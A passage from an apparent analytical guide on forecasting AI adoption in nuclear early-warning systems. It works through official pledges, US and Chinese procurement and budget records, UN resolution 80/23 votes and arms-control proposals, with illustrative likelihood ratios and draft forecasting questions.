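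- **Scope:** whether the words cover the decision, its execution, the information behind it or a named system, and which technology they cover.
- **Tense:** whether the speaker describes what states should do, what this state will do, or what it does now.
- **Translation:** whether the text is the original, an official translation or an unofficial one.

The forecaster should record each sentence separately, because one speech can both make a pledge and describe a programme. The forecaster should then assign each entry a likelihood ratio for a specific question. Two people should do this separately and discuss any large difference. Repeated wording should count only once. For example, France's 2026 report refers to its 2022 promise, so it adds almost nothing to the earlier evidence.

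The table codes Cotton's sentence on adopting AI and the Chinese sentence on human control. The question for each is whether that country's warning crews will be using machine learning to classify tracks by the end of 2029. The ratios are illustrative.

| | Cotton's testimony, March 2025 | China's white paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The commander of US nuclear forces, to Congress | The State Council, China's cabinet |
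| Authority | High: Cotton knew the command's plans, and Congress could follow up | High for declared policy, low for what military engineers are building |
| Scope | AI in "the nuclear systems architecture", with no mention of warning | "Relevant weapons systems", with no mention of nuclear weapons or warning |
| Tense | A possible future step | What "is essential" for states to do |
| Translation | English original | Official English version, to check against the Chinese |
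| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1 |

The ratio of 1.5 assumes that, among states with similarly open militaries, 60% of those that adopt and 40% of those that do not would produce such a sentence. It would raise an estimate from 40% to 50%. The same sentence would be slight evidence against the United States having already adopted AI in early warning by March 2025, because a commander who speaks of bridging a gap implies that the gap still exists.

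The translation entry can matter more than it does here. Saalman notes that the official English version of the white paper introduced a new term, "human primacy". An English-speaking forecaster might mistake that for a new policy when only the translation had changed. The sentence from the Biden–Xi meeting needs the same care, because the familiar English text comes from the American readout.

### Two questions about future wording

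A forecasting question about the next Nuclear Posture Review would probably never resolve. But the commander of Strategic Command normally submits a written statement to Congress every year, and the 2025 statement contained the broad promise.

> Title: Will Strategic Command's 2027 statement to Congress promise a human role in informing nuclear decisions?
>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 January and 30 September 2027, the commander of US Strategic Command submits to a congressional committee a public written statement that commits the United States to keeping people involved in both informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. It need not use the 2022 wording. A promise that covers only the decision, or only its execution, resolves No, as does a statement with no promise. Spoken answers do not count. If the commander submits no public written statement in that period,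 the question is annulled.

An illustrative starting estimate is 75%. The promise has survived a change of president, but it could be cut from any new text. The strategy review will feed into new guidance on using nuclear weapons, and Liang notes that the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of the changes 60 days in advance. That summary may offer an earlier clue, but it may be classified, so it makes a poor resolution source.

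> **By the end of 2028, will China promise human control over the information behind a nuclear decision?**
>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the Chinese government publishes a document or joint statement that commits China to human control or involvement in detecting or assessing a nuclear attack, or in other actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. Otherwise it resolves No. General phrases such as "relevant weapons systems" do not count. The Chinese text prevails over any translation. If two readers of Chinese who have no forecast on the question disagree about its meaning, a third decides.

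China says it has published 12 white papers on arms control and defence since 1995, or about one every two and a half years. At that rate, there is a 55% chance of at least one in the two-year window. If a new paper had a 5% chance of containing the broad wording, white papers would contribute about 3 percentage points. Joint statements might add 2 more, since leaders are meeting often. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders held their first three-way summit in November 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The total is about 5%, again with illustrative inputs.

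A companion question could be whether China will repeat, in a document of its own, the narrower promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It warrants a much higher probability. If both questions resolved No, that would suggest Beijing prefers not to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together at all, but it would be weak evidence of what China is putting in its radars.

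## Reading procurement and budget records

A missile-warning system costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so even a secretive military usually leaves some records when it buys one. Officials write down what they need, ask for research money, invite bids, sign contracts, test the product, accept it and pay to keep it running. Each step produces its own kind of document, which is evidence of a different stage of adoption.

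| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A commander wants the capability | Whether anyone will pay for it |
| Research budget line | Research is planned or under way | Whether the legislature grants the money and the work succeeds |
| Solicitation | The military is looking for a supplier | Whether any firm wins the work |
| Contract | The contract stage | Whether the firm delivers and crews ever use the product |
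| Test report | The test stage | Whether crews on duty will receive the results |
| Acceptance notice | Fielding of the system as a whole | Whether the system contains learned software |
| Upkeep contract or audit | The system is still in service | Whether crews could manage without it |

American records mostly mention machine learning in early documents, when the military wants to attract bidders who know the technique. Later documents, which could show fielding, tend to describe what a system does but not how its software works. A forecaster therefore rarely finds a single document showing both that a system uses machine learning and that it has been fielded.

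### The United States, from budget to contract

The US Space Force runs the satellites that detect missile launches. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $6.4 billion in research funds for three missile warning and tracking programmes, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Of this, $1.5 billion is for Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), which will replace the current infrared satellites. These amounts show that the United States is rebuilding its warning system, but not whether the new system will use AI.

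AI appears in the details of individual budget lines. *Next Generation OPIR*, a page on HigherGov, a site that summarises federal budget documents, covers a single fiscal 2026 line of $189.6 million. Part of that money is for combining data from present and future sensors, with AI and machine learning "to manage the cognitive workload of operators". The wording is HigherGov's, so a forecaster should check it against the Pentagon's text. If it is accurate, the line is good evidence of research on machine-learning software for warning data.

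Major Ana Clark, who leads a Space Force software laboratory called the OPIR Tools, Applications and Processing (TAP) Lab, told Payload that the lab was considering a "virtual operator" that could "take out maybe the pieces that are low priority", leaving crews to concentrate on the rest. This would count as adoption once crews on duty worked from what the software left them. The lab has also produced unclassified synthetic data that companies can use to develop algorithms. These data make it easier for small firms to compete, but, as with all simulated launches, nobody knows how closely they resemble a real attack.

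Two procurement records explicitly mention machine learning. The first is a solicitation called "OPIR TAP Lab AI/ML Applications". It appears in *SpEC Projects*, a review of 2024 by NSTXL, which runs a consortium through which the Space Force buys prototypes. The Space Force wanted applications including "target detection, tracking, and characterization of infrared (IR) events", which are the right functions for early warning. The review lists the solicitation as "Under Evaluation", so the Space Force had not yet chosen a supplier at that point.

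The second is a contract that the Space Force awarded on 14 November 2024 to Etegent Technologies, a small business. Its official description begins "to accelerate artificial intelligence/machine learning (AI/ML) to prepare for proliferated missile warning". ("Proliferated" refers to the large numbers of satellites that the Space Force plans to use.) The full description, as G2Xchange reproduces it, also covers missile tracking and missile defence. *Air Force Award FA881025CB002*, from the award tracker Federal Compass, lists a ceiling of $1.7 million, of which the government had committed about $1 million, and only one bidder.

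This is the best public evidence that learned software for American missile warning has reached the contract stage, though it is modest. The contract ceiling is about a thousandth of one year's request for Next-Gen OPIR. A firm can develop and demonstrate an algorithm for that money, but it would struggle to certify one for a warning centre. The phrase "to prepare for" also suggests that the work is for future satellites.

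An older award supports the same conclusion. Monch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* reports that Decisive Analytics won a contract, when the Air Force still ran this work, to bring machine learning to real-time target detection at the same TAP Lab. The Space Force was still asking for machine-learning detection in 2024. It may have wanted better algorithms than the crews already had, but it seems more likely that the earlier ones never reached the crews, because laboratories produce many algorithms that nobody fields. The contract alone doesn't show which happened.

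### The United States, from test to upkeep

The later documents are easiest to follow for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the new ground system that processes data from the warning satellites. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), a form that accompanies each research request to Congress, already included the programme. An early delivery went to a centre that uses infrared data for battlefield awareness and technical intelligence. SpaceWar reports that operators there tested it on real events alongside the older system, which is a clear example of the test stage.

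On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a second delivery, this one for missile warning by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado, according to its developer, SciTec (2025). The official notice from Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, quotes the programme manager on "improved sensor processing, extended tracking, and faster threat detection". Given both documents, crews are very probably working with new software. But better conventional code could produce each of those improvements, and none of the phrases identifies machine learning. For illustration, if 90% of systems with learned software and 75% of systems without it would receive such praise, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 30% estimate of adoption rises to 34%.

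The design of FORGE may also make later documents less informative. In 2025 Space Systems Command awarded a follow-on contract for the system's framework, which it describes as a foundation for "developing, managing, and hosting mission data processing applications". The military could therefore add a learned classifier to an already accepted system as another application, perhaps without a separate acceptance notice. The Pentagon's buying methods may have the same effect. In written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2026, Ainsworth said that the Space Force's approach "prioritizes speed and adaptability by fielding minimum viable products" and then improving them. If crews receive an early version and engineers refine it in service, it becomes much harder to tell testing from fielding. Question writers can deal with this by asking whether crews on duty received the output,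 whatever the military called the version.

Maintenance records can also show whether a state has fielded AI. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of NC3 modernisation, cites the Pentagon inspector general's 2024 evaluation of engineering support for the Upgraded Early Warning Radar. Hays describes the upgrade as better digital signal processing and greater sensitivity. Audits like this are useful because auditors have no product to sell, and a remark about retraining a model or replacing its training data would be excellent evidence of fielding. Reports by Congress's auditors, the GAO, are another source. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* reports a plan to replenish the low-orbit tracking satellites every two years, so there will be regular occasions for new software and paperwork.

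### How far the United States has got

The February 2025 workshop found that AI is already in parts of early warning, while Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI is taking a back seat at the Pentagon. These findings differ largely because workshop participants mostly had rule-based software in mind, while Scharre and Depp were asked about the department's priorities. A military can run old automation in its warning centres and still give new nuclear AI little attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the workshop, much of the American system was too old to support AI in operations right away, and the government had no agreed process for judging proposals to add it. Participants expected AI to spread gradually.

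Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to use AI at the points in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where people make the critical choices. That finding does not rule out using AI to process sensor data. Hays reports that engineers are exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter. Hays does not describe either as a tool that warning crews already use.

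The records show research and contracts for machine-learning software for detection, tracking and classification, along with some related experiments. Such software may plausibly have been fielded for missile warning, but the public record doesn't establish this. The small size of the Etegent contract fits fairly well with AI having a secondary role, but the public record would look much the same if there were a larger classified programme.

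### China

The Chinese record has the opposite problem, a confident summary based on thin documentation. In the summary of the 2026 SIPRI study, Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems into which China "has integrated" AI for decision-making and situational awareness. The body of the study more cautiously introduces these systems as those with "the strongest potential for AI integration", and its evidence on warning consists of a few items.

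- In 2015 the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began work on deep learning for target detection, including ways to combine data from several radars.
- The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles.
- In 2020 institutes of another state aerospace company and units of the military's Strategic Support Force ordered systems for satellites, some of them for fusing data from several sources.
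- In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force reportedly awarded a contract for an AI-based "early warning platform".

The first two are research. The radar work is the most relevant because it concerns the right sensors and a function that matters in early warning. Eleven years is long enough for a laboratory project to have either reached a radar station or failed. The satellite orders reached the contract stage, but Saalman discusses them under remote sensing and imagery analysis, which serve many purposes besides missile warning.

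The last item is a false positive. The platform detects cyber threats, and its supplier, EverSec, supports China's national computer emergency team. A search of tender notices for "AI" and "early warning" would return it, and a careless adjudicator could wrongly resolve a question because of it.

Most of the contracts in Saalman's account date from 2020 and come from a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They are older than almost everything that people now mean by military AI. They also come from notices that the Chinese military and its suppliers chose to publish. The later study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals found none on nuclear decisions, but it too covers only what was published.

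How much that absence should count depends on how likely a real programme would be to leave a public notice. If, for illustration, a Chinese programme for learned warning software had a 10% chance of producing a notice that researchers could recognise, finding none would lower a 50% estimate that such a programme exists to 47%. If the chance were 60%, finding none would lower the estimate to 29%. For nuclear warning, 10% seems closer to the truth, because the military can order from a state-owned company without publishing anything.

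China's warning network is growing quickly. Saalman cites a US Air Force-sponsored study describing over-the-horizon radars, satellite early warning and radars for low-flying cruise missiles, with the data going to joint command posts in each theatre that also run conventional operations. Machine-learning software bought for air defence could therefore end up handling nuclear warning data without any document linking the software to nuclear warning.

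The Chinese evidence supports claims of research on learned software for radars and of contracts for related satellite functions. Claims that China has tested or fielded such software in missile warning are guesses. A forecaster may still agree with the 2022 forecasters that China is the likelier adopter, but the tender notices add little support for that view.

### Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel

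The best evidence of whether Britain has adopted AI in early warning may be in American records. Britain relies on American satellites, and one of the radars in Hays's account of the US early-warning network is at Fylingdales in Yorkshire. Machine-learning software could therefore reach Britain's early-warning system through an American upgrade, and the first public sign would probably be in a US budget document or audit.

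France's visible uses of AI are in aircraft. Saalman mentions upgrades to the Mirage fleet for targeting and reconnaissance, and a device from the French firm Thales that speeds up image processing on the Rafale fighter. Both aircraft types can have nuclear roles, so it is easy to miscount these upgrades as AI in early warning, but neither aircraft is part of a system that warns national leaders of a missile attack.

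India publishes a lot about military AI but leaves out nuclear matters. A July 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers a wide range of AI uses and, Saalman notes, doesn't contain the word "nuclear". The head of an Indian defence laboratory said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline missile production. Saalman found only a few academic papers about what AI might do in missile defence.

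Israel hosts an American AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar, so part of its sensor network also appears in US records. Its own purchases are harder to see. Pakistan's are the hardest to see of the five, because there are public statements about human control but very little information about what its warning centres buy. For these two states, failing to find a contract should barely change the estimated probability of AI adoption.

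### How the paper trail misleads

Much of the material that is easiest to find is marketing written by contractors. SciTec, for example, headed its FORGE announcement "Revolutionary Missile Warning System". Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026), an article about missile threats and overloaded operators, says that AI "is increasingly used as a decision-support tool" as systems mature. The sentence names no customer, system or date, so it is close to worthless as evidence that American warning crews use such tools now, though the context could easily suggest that they do. It does show that a large supplier expects demand.

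A subtler error is to treat projects for neighbouring missions as direct evidence about early warning. The U.S. Space Force's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) is a solicitation that lists machine learning, AI and real-time data processing among its keywords, and it comes from the same service that runs missile warning. But its subject is space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a network that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, also serves a neighbouring mission. Hays notes that it has not been formally part of nuclear operations. Such projects raise the odds of adoption in early warning a little, because engineers can move a working technique from one mission to another, but they are mainly evidence about their own missions.

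The same contract can be counted more than once because several sites, including Federal Compass and G2Xchange, copy the government's award database. A search for the Etegent contract, for example, can return the same $1.7 million award several times under slightly different titles. Duplicates have the same contract number. Trade articles on the budget can also lead to double counting because they repeat one another.

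Money also moves between budget lines, so a fall in one line does not necessarily mean that a programme is being cut. The Next-Gen OPIR line on HigherGov fell from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2021 to $126 million in 2022, but Breaking Defense reports that the Space Force now funds the programme through several lines, so most of the money had probably gone elsewhere in the same budget. HigherGov's *Resilient Missile Warning Missile Tracking* shows a request of zero for fiscal 2026 on a ground-processing line for the newer satellites. Here too, a forecaster should look for a successor before concluding that the work has stopped. More lines will change, because all three warning programmes are to go under a single new office.

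Budget records are least useful when a programme moves into the classified budget. Machi, in *Fiscal 2027 Request Positions Space Force To Ramp Up R&D Portfolio*, reports that the request would roughly triple the Space Force's classified research budget. Defense Daily's *Aerospace Report Examines Defense And Space Growth In FY ‘27 Budget Request* reports that classified work, missile warning, the tracking of moving targets, and command and control together make up more than 75% of the growth. Because the figure combines these categories, outsiders can't tell how much of the classified money is for warning. Even the first document in the procurement chain can be partly hidden, as when U.S. Space Command (2025) publishes a list of the technologies it wants and notes that a more detailed one exists at higher classification levels.

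As more of the work becomes secret, a lack of public records becomes weaker evidence that a state isn't pursuing AI. If references to AI appear in the open budget through 2026 and disappear in 2027, a forecaster shouldn't conclude that the state has abandoned the work. Their disappearance might even be a weak sign of success, since a tool that works in a real warning centre is more sensitive than one in a laboratory. The evidence would be stronger only if several references disappeared at once from budget lines that otherwise continued.

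### How late warning programmes run

Forecasters have to decide how much to trust the dates promised in contracts and budget lines. American warning satellites have a poor record of meeting such dates. The first geostationary satellite of the current infrared constellation reached orbit in 2011, about nine years behind its original schedule. The first polar satellite of the constellation's successor, Next-Gen OPIR, was due for launch in 2028, but the fiscal 2027 request contains no money for the polar programme, according to ExecutiveBiz. The same request removes the funds for deploying two other Next-Gen OPIR satellites by 2030.

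None of these three dated plans is on course, but three cases are too few to show that such programmes are never on time. The rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally, which gives 1 in 5. This is a rough base rate for meeting the first announced date, and it is probably somewhat low, because programmes in trouble get more press coverage, all three cases come from one family of satellites, and Congress may restore the money. A forecaster could improve on it by going through the auditors' yearly reviews and recording the first promised date and the actual date for every warning radar, satellite and ground system.

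Satellites are also an imperfect comparison for software, and FORGE is a closer one. The Air Force described it in a February 2018 budget exhibit, and the warning squadron's delivery came seven years and seven months later, in September 2025. That interval doesn't measure delay, because the programme was delivered in pieces, as intended. It still isn't finished, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the fiscal 2027 request includes another $97.7 million for it.

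If a learned classifier took as long, counting from the 2024 solicitation, it would reach the warning floor around 2032. It could go faster, since the framework it would run on now exists and the Space Force can buy quickly. NSTXL reports that one part of FORGE went from a request for proposals to awards in under eight months. Testing and certification are the slow part, and they would normally follow a contract of about two years, like Etegent's. Adoption by the end of 2029 is therefore possible but tight, while adoption by the end of 2027 would require software that is already well into testing. That 20% is also a reason to be cautious about contractors' timetables.

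### A question for one document

The safest source for a procurement question is a document that officials have to write every year. One example is the Space Force's research budget book, which the Department of the Air Force posts with the rest of the service's budget.

> Title: Will the Space Force report in its fiscal 2028 research budget book that missile-warning crews use machine learning?
>
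> This resolves Yes if the Space Force's unclassified research, development, test and evaluation justification book, published with the president's fiscal 2028 budget request, states that a unit performing missile warning has machine-learning software, or software trained on data, in operational use. The statement can appear under any budget line. Plans, prototypes and laboratory demonstrations do not count, nor does software that serves only battlefield awareness, technical intelligence, missile defence or the tracking of objects in orbit. Describing the software only as "artificial intelligence" or "automation" is not enough. The question opens on 1 February 2027, and forecasting ends when the book appears. If the Space Force publishes corrections by 31 December 2027, the corrected text counts. If it has not published the book by that date, the question is annulled.

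The wording is "any budget line" because lines split, merge and drop to zero. The annulment date allows plenty of time for a late budget, since the fiscal 2026 budget came out only on 30 June 2025. The exclusions would keep both the Etegent contract and the phrase about operators' workload from counting.

The probability of a Yes should be low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that crews will be using such software by then, a 10% chance that the Space Force would report it in this book if they were, and a 1% chance that loose wording would produce a Yes if they weren't. The chance of a Yes is then about 4%. A Yes would raise the estimate of adoption from 30% to about 81%. A No would lower it only to 28%, so even a No in several successive budgets would leave considerable doubt.

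## Using arms control proposals and votes

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in NC3, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. A question about that vote is among the easiest in this field to settle. The vote has a date, the UN publishes the result, and no government can hide it, so the disclosure probability is practically 100%.

States' votes and their support for summit texts provide almost no evidence about which of them are adopting AI in early warning. Both depend mostly on alliances, wording and attitudes to the UN, which have little connection with the software in a warning centre.

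### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding, calls for "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and to promise that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

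The resolution does not contain the words "early warning". Chinese officials use "NC3" more narrowly than American ones, so two governments could accept the same sentence and disagree about whether it covers a radar. Even under the broader American usage, the resolution leaves as much room for a machine-learning track classifier as the national pledges do.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained. An analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits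 for NC3, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan said the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how states manage and disclose their systems.

### What the vote reveals

Three of the nine states that voted against the resolution have no nuclear weapons, and so no nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to protect. Among nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain and France voted against it despite having promised human involvement in the steps that inform a nuclear decision, while China and India, which have promised less, abstained. The resolution's preamble even takes note of the British and French promise.

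The United States also changed its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The change of administration explains that vote much better than any change in American missile warning would.

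With illustrative numbers, knowing a state's vote improves the forecast very little. Suppose a nuclear-armed state has a 5% chance of voting for the next such resolution if it is adopting AI in early warning and a 10% chance if it is not. If the forecaster starts with a 60% estimate of adoption, knowing the vote would reduce the expected squared error by less than 1%. In the earlier example with the same starting estimate, answering the question about a published missile-tracking contract reduced it by about 16%.

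The reasons governments give for their votes are slightly better evidence than the votes themselves. A government with no interest in AI for NC3 has less cause to complain that a resolution leaves out AI's benefits. But the objection is also convenient for a government that dislikes the resolution on other grounds, so it seems to deserve a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2 (illustrative), which would raise a 40% estimate to 44%.

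### The next vote

Once a text passes the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the full Assembly is very likely to adopt it. Resolution 80/23 passed in committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, nearly the same as the final count, and Klare had called adoption "almost certain" beforehand. Votes on texts that return every year are just as predictable. The call for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East passed the Assembly by 176 votes to 1 in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. The 2025 edition lists a vote of 173 to 3.

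Resolution 80/23 put its subject on the agenda for the General Assembly's 2026 session, but an agenda item doesn't oblige anyone to propose a new text. It is unclear from press coverage up to early December 2026 whether there was a successor or a vote on one. The best source is the UN's own record. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the sponsors and votes for every text of the 2025 session, and the 2026 list should settle both questions.

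A forecaster who relies on headlines could easily count the wrong event. In November 2026 another UN committee approved a Russian draft on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. That draft excludes military uses. On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons issued a declaration that mentions early warning and calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. But all nine of those states boycotted the conference, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

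Despite that boycott, Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, credited the conference with influencing a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Even if she is right, those concessions concern victims of past tests, so they are poor evidence that the same pressure would affect decisions about missile-warning centres.

Since passage is nearly certain, a question about who votes for a successor is more interesting than one about whether it passes.

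> **Will any nuclear-armed state vote for a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by the end of 2028?**
>
> The question resolves Yes if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution mainly about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and the UN records at least one of the nine nuclear-armed states as voting in favour. Committee votes do not count, nor do resolutions on military AI in general. Adoption without a vote resolves Yes. The original vote stands even if a state later tells the UN that it meant to vote differently. If the Assembly adopts no such resolution in that period, the question is annulled.

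The sentence about later corrections is included because the UN also records how states intended to vote. An illustrative estimate is 10%, with most of that probability coming from the three states that abstained. A Yes would be a significant diplomatic change but weak evidence about the software in early-warning systems.

### Summits and their texts

Outside the UN, the main forum has been a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. In the Seoul text, which China declined to endorse, states promised human control over all actions that inform a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association credits the summits with important work but says that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear operations.

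A separate American initiative shows why a forecasting question should be about a particular clause. The first version of the US political declaration on military AI, in 2023, proposed human control over actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The published version omits this proposal. Someone who correctly forecast that the declaration would appear would have been wrong to count it as progress on nuclear weapons.

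The UN's first general exchange on military AI has also produced little so far. It took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*), and the Arms Control Association describes it as inconclusive.

### Firebreaks, reviews and reports

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Kimball (2026) cites the appeal in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to support several more specific proposals. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such measures.

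The best known is the firebreak, an automatic barrier that stops software from taking a step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. In the association's example, the AI that helps with early warning is not physically connected to the launch systems. It could alert an officer that missiles are coming, but only a person could start an order to fire. This would prevent a launch that no one had approved, but it would not protect against a false assessment that the officer believes.

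A firebreak between early-warning and launch systems doesn't restrict AI in early warning, and might encourage it. A general who doubts that learned software belongs near nuclear weapons may accept a classifier once engineers can show that it has no path to the launch system. Agreement on firebreaks would therefore be a reason to lower estimates of the risk of accidental launch, but it could also justify a slightly higher estimate of adoption.

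Fail-safe reviews examine the warning systems themselves. A government studies how its nuclear weapons and the systems around them could fail, and fixes what it finds. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised an independent fail-safe review that included the warning and attack-assessment system. Kimball now wants independent audits of how nuclear-armed states use AI. A review might delay fielding while experts test the software, or it might remove the last objection to fielding. Outsiders could see a law or order requiring the review, but probably not its findings.

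Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and the association's version has them report to a standing group of governmental experts. This proposal would help forecasters most because it would mainly raise the disclosure probability. As another illustration, if regular reports raised that probability from 35% to 60% for a state with a 50% chance of adopting, the chance of a publicly known adoption would rise from 17.5% to 30%, even though the state's plans had not changed. The added disclosure also gives secretive governments a reason to refuse. Resolution 80/23 asked only for voluntary information that did not harm national security, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

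Kimball wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. This proposal hardly mentions AI, but it is the measure most likely to reduce adoption, because states would have much less need for faster assessments. It is also one of the least likely to succeed, since American officials said in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change.

### How often such proposals succeed

Too few agreements on AI in nuclear systems exist to give a base rate, so a forecaster has to use base rates from related subjects. The last three conferences to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, so the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of reaching it. A measure covering secret systems should get a lower probability, although it might need the consent of only two or three governments.

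Talks on autonomous weapons offer another comparison. They ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking, which left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

The one clear success is the sentence on human control that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024. It was short, it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, and it came out of a leaders' meeting. Detailed measures need long technical talks, and those were not happening in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February. In September Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. The administration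 would dispute that. It told the treaty conference that it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and testing, but the association considers the offer too vague to lead anywhere.

Leaders are still meeting, though. Trump and Xi were due to hold a summit in Washington in September, and the three-way summit with Russia followed in November. A forecaster should therefore assign a much higher probability to another short statement than to any agreement that would require technical changes. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

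| Event by the end of 2028 | What would settle the question | Chance | Effect on the chance of adoption in early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American and Chinese leaders repeat the 2024 promise | Published accounts from both governments | 35% | Almost none |
| A new summit text on military AI includes a nuclear clause | The text and the list of states that endorse it | 35% | Almost none |
| The US Congress orders a review of AI in missile warning | The text of the law | 25% | Might delay fielding |
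| The United States and China agree on firebreaks | A joint text or matching statements | 10% | Could raise or lower it |
| A nuclear-armed state starts regular reports to an expert body | The body's published records | 5% | Small, but disclosure becomes likelier |
| The United States or Russia gives up prompt retaliation | A published change of policy | 2% | Would lower it |

Governments agree most readily to what they were going to do anyway, so the events that are easiest to bring about are mostly the least important.

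### Linked questions

A forecaster can ask about a measure's effect by writing the same question twice, once assuming the measure passes and once assuming it does not. The pair below uses the American track-classification question drafted earlier.

Questions A and B have the same wording: "Will evidence published by the end of 2033 show that US missile-warning crews were using machine learning to classify tracks at any time from 2029 to 2031?" Question A applies if, by 31 December 2028, the United States and China publish a joint text, or matching statements, promising that software used to detect or assess a missile attack will have no direct connection to systems that can launch nuclear weapons. Question B applies if they do not. Once the condition is settled, the adjudicators annul the question that does not apply. Both questions use the earlier question's rules on sources, its exclusions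 and its default of No.

The deadline for the condition comes before the period in which adoption counts, so the measure can affect the outcome. The two questions have to match word for word, or the difference between the forecasts could come from the wording.

Forecasters could give 34% for Question A and 53% for Question B even if the agreement had no effect on adoption, so the 19-percentage-point difference doesn't show that the agreement would reduce the chance of adoption by that much.

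Suppose relations between the two countries have a 30% chance of being calm and a 70% chance of being tense. The chance of an agreement is 30% if relations are calm and 2% if they are tense. The United States adopts in 30% of calm futures and 60% of tense ones, whether or not there is an agreement. For simplicity, every adoption becomes public. An agreement then occurs in 10.4% of futures. The United States adopts in 34% of the futures with an agreement, which are mostly calm, and in 53% of those without one, which are mostly tense. The difference arises because calm relations make an agreement more likely and adoption less likely.

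The opposite bias is also possible. If rapid adoption frightens both governments into signing, adoption may be higher when an agreement exists than when none does, even if the agreement works. An accident in a warning centre could have a similar effect, because it would show that the software was already in use and create demand for a firebreak.

Secrecy also makes an agreement's effect hard to judge. The United States might have a 50% chance of adopting AI in its warning systems whether or not it signs an agreement, but disclose less about those systems after signing. If the chance of disclosing adoption fell from 35% to 20%, forecasts of publicly known adoption would be about 18% without the agreement and 10% with it. The agreement would seem to have nearly halved adoption when it had only made adoption harder to see. A measure that required regular reports could seem to increase adoption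 because it made adoption easier to see.

Splitting the pair again can remove some of the false effect. A question writer could first ask whether Washington and Beijing will hold formal nuclear talks in 2027, as a rough sign of calm relations, and then write a linked pair for each answer. If talks were a perfect sign of calm in the example above, the two forecasts in each pair would match, at 30% if talks were held and 60% if they were not, and the false effect would disappear. This only works for causes the writer has thought of, and it divides the forecasters' attention among four questions, three of which will be annulled.

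Close votes make it easier to separate a proposal's effect from other causes. If Congress is evenly divided on an amendment that orders a review of AI in missile warning, forecasters can estimate the probability of adoption just before the vote and again within the hour. Relations with China will not have changed in that time, so more of any shift in the estimate should come from the amendment. Some will still come from what the vote reveals about the mood in Congress, and the forecasters may be wrong about what a review would do.

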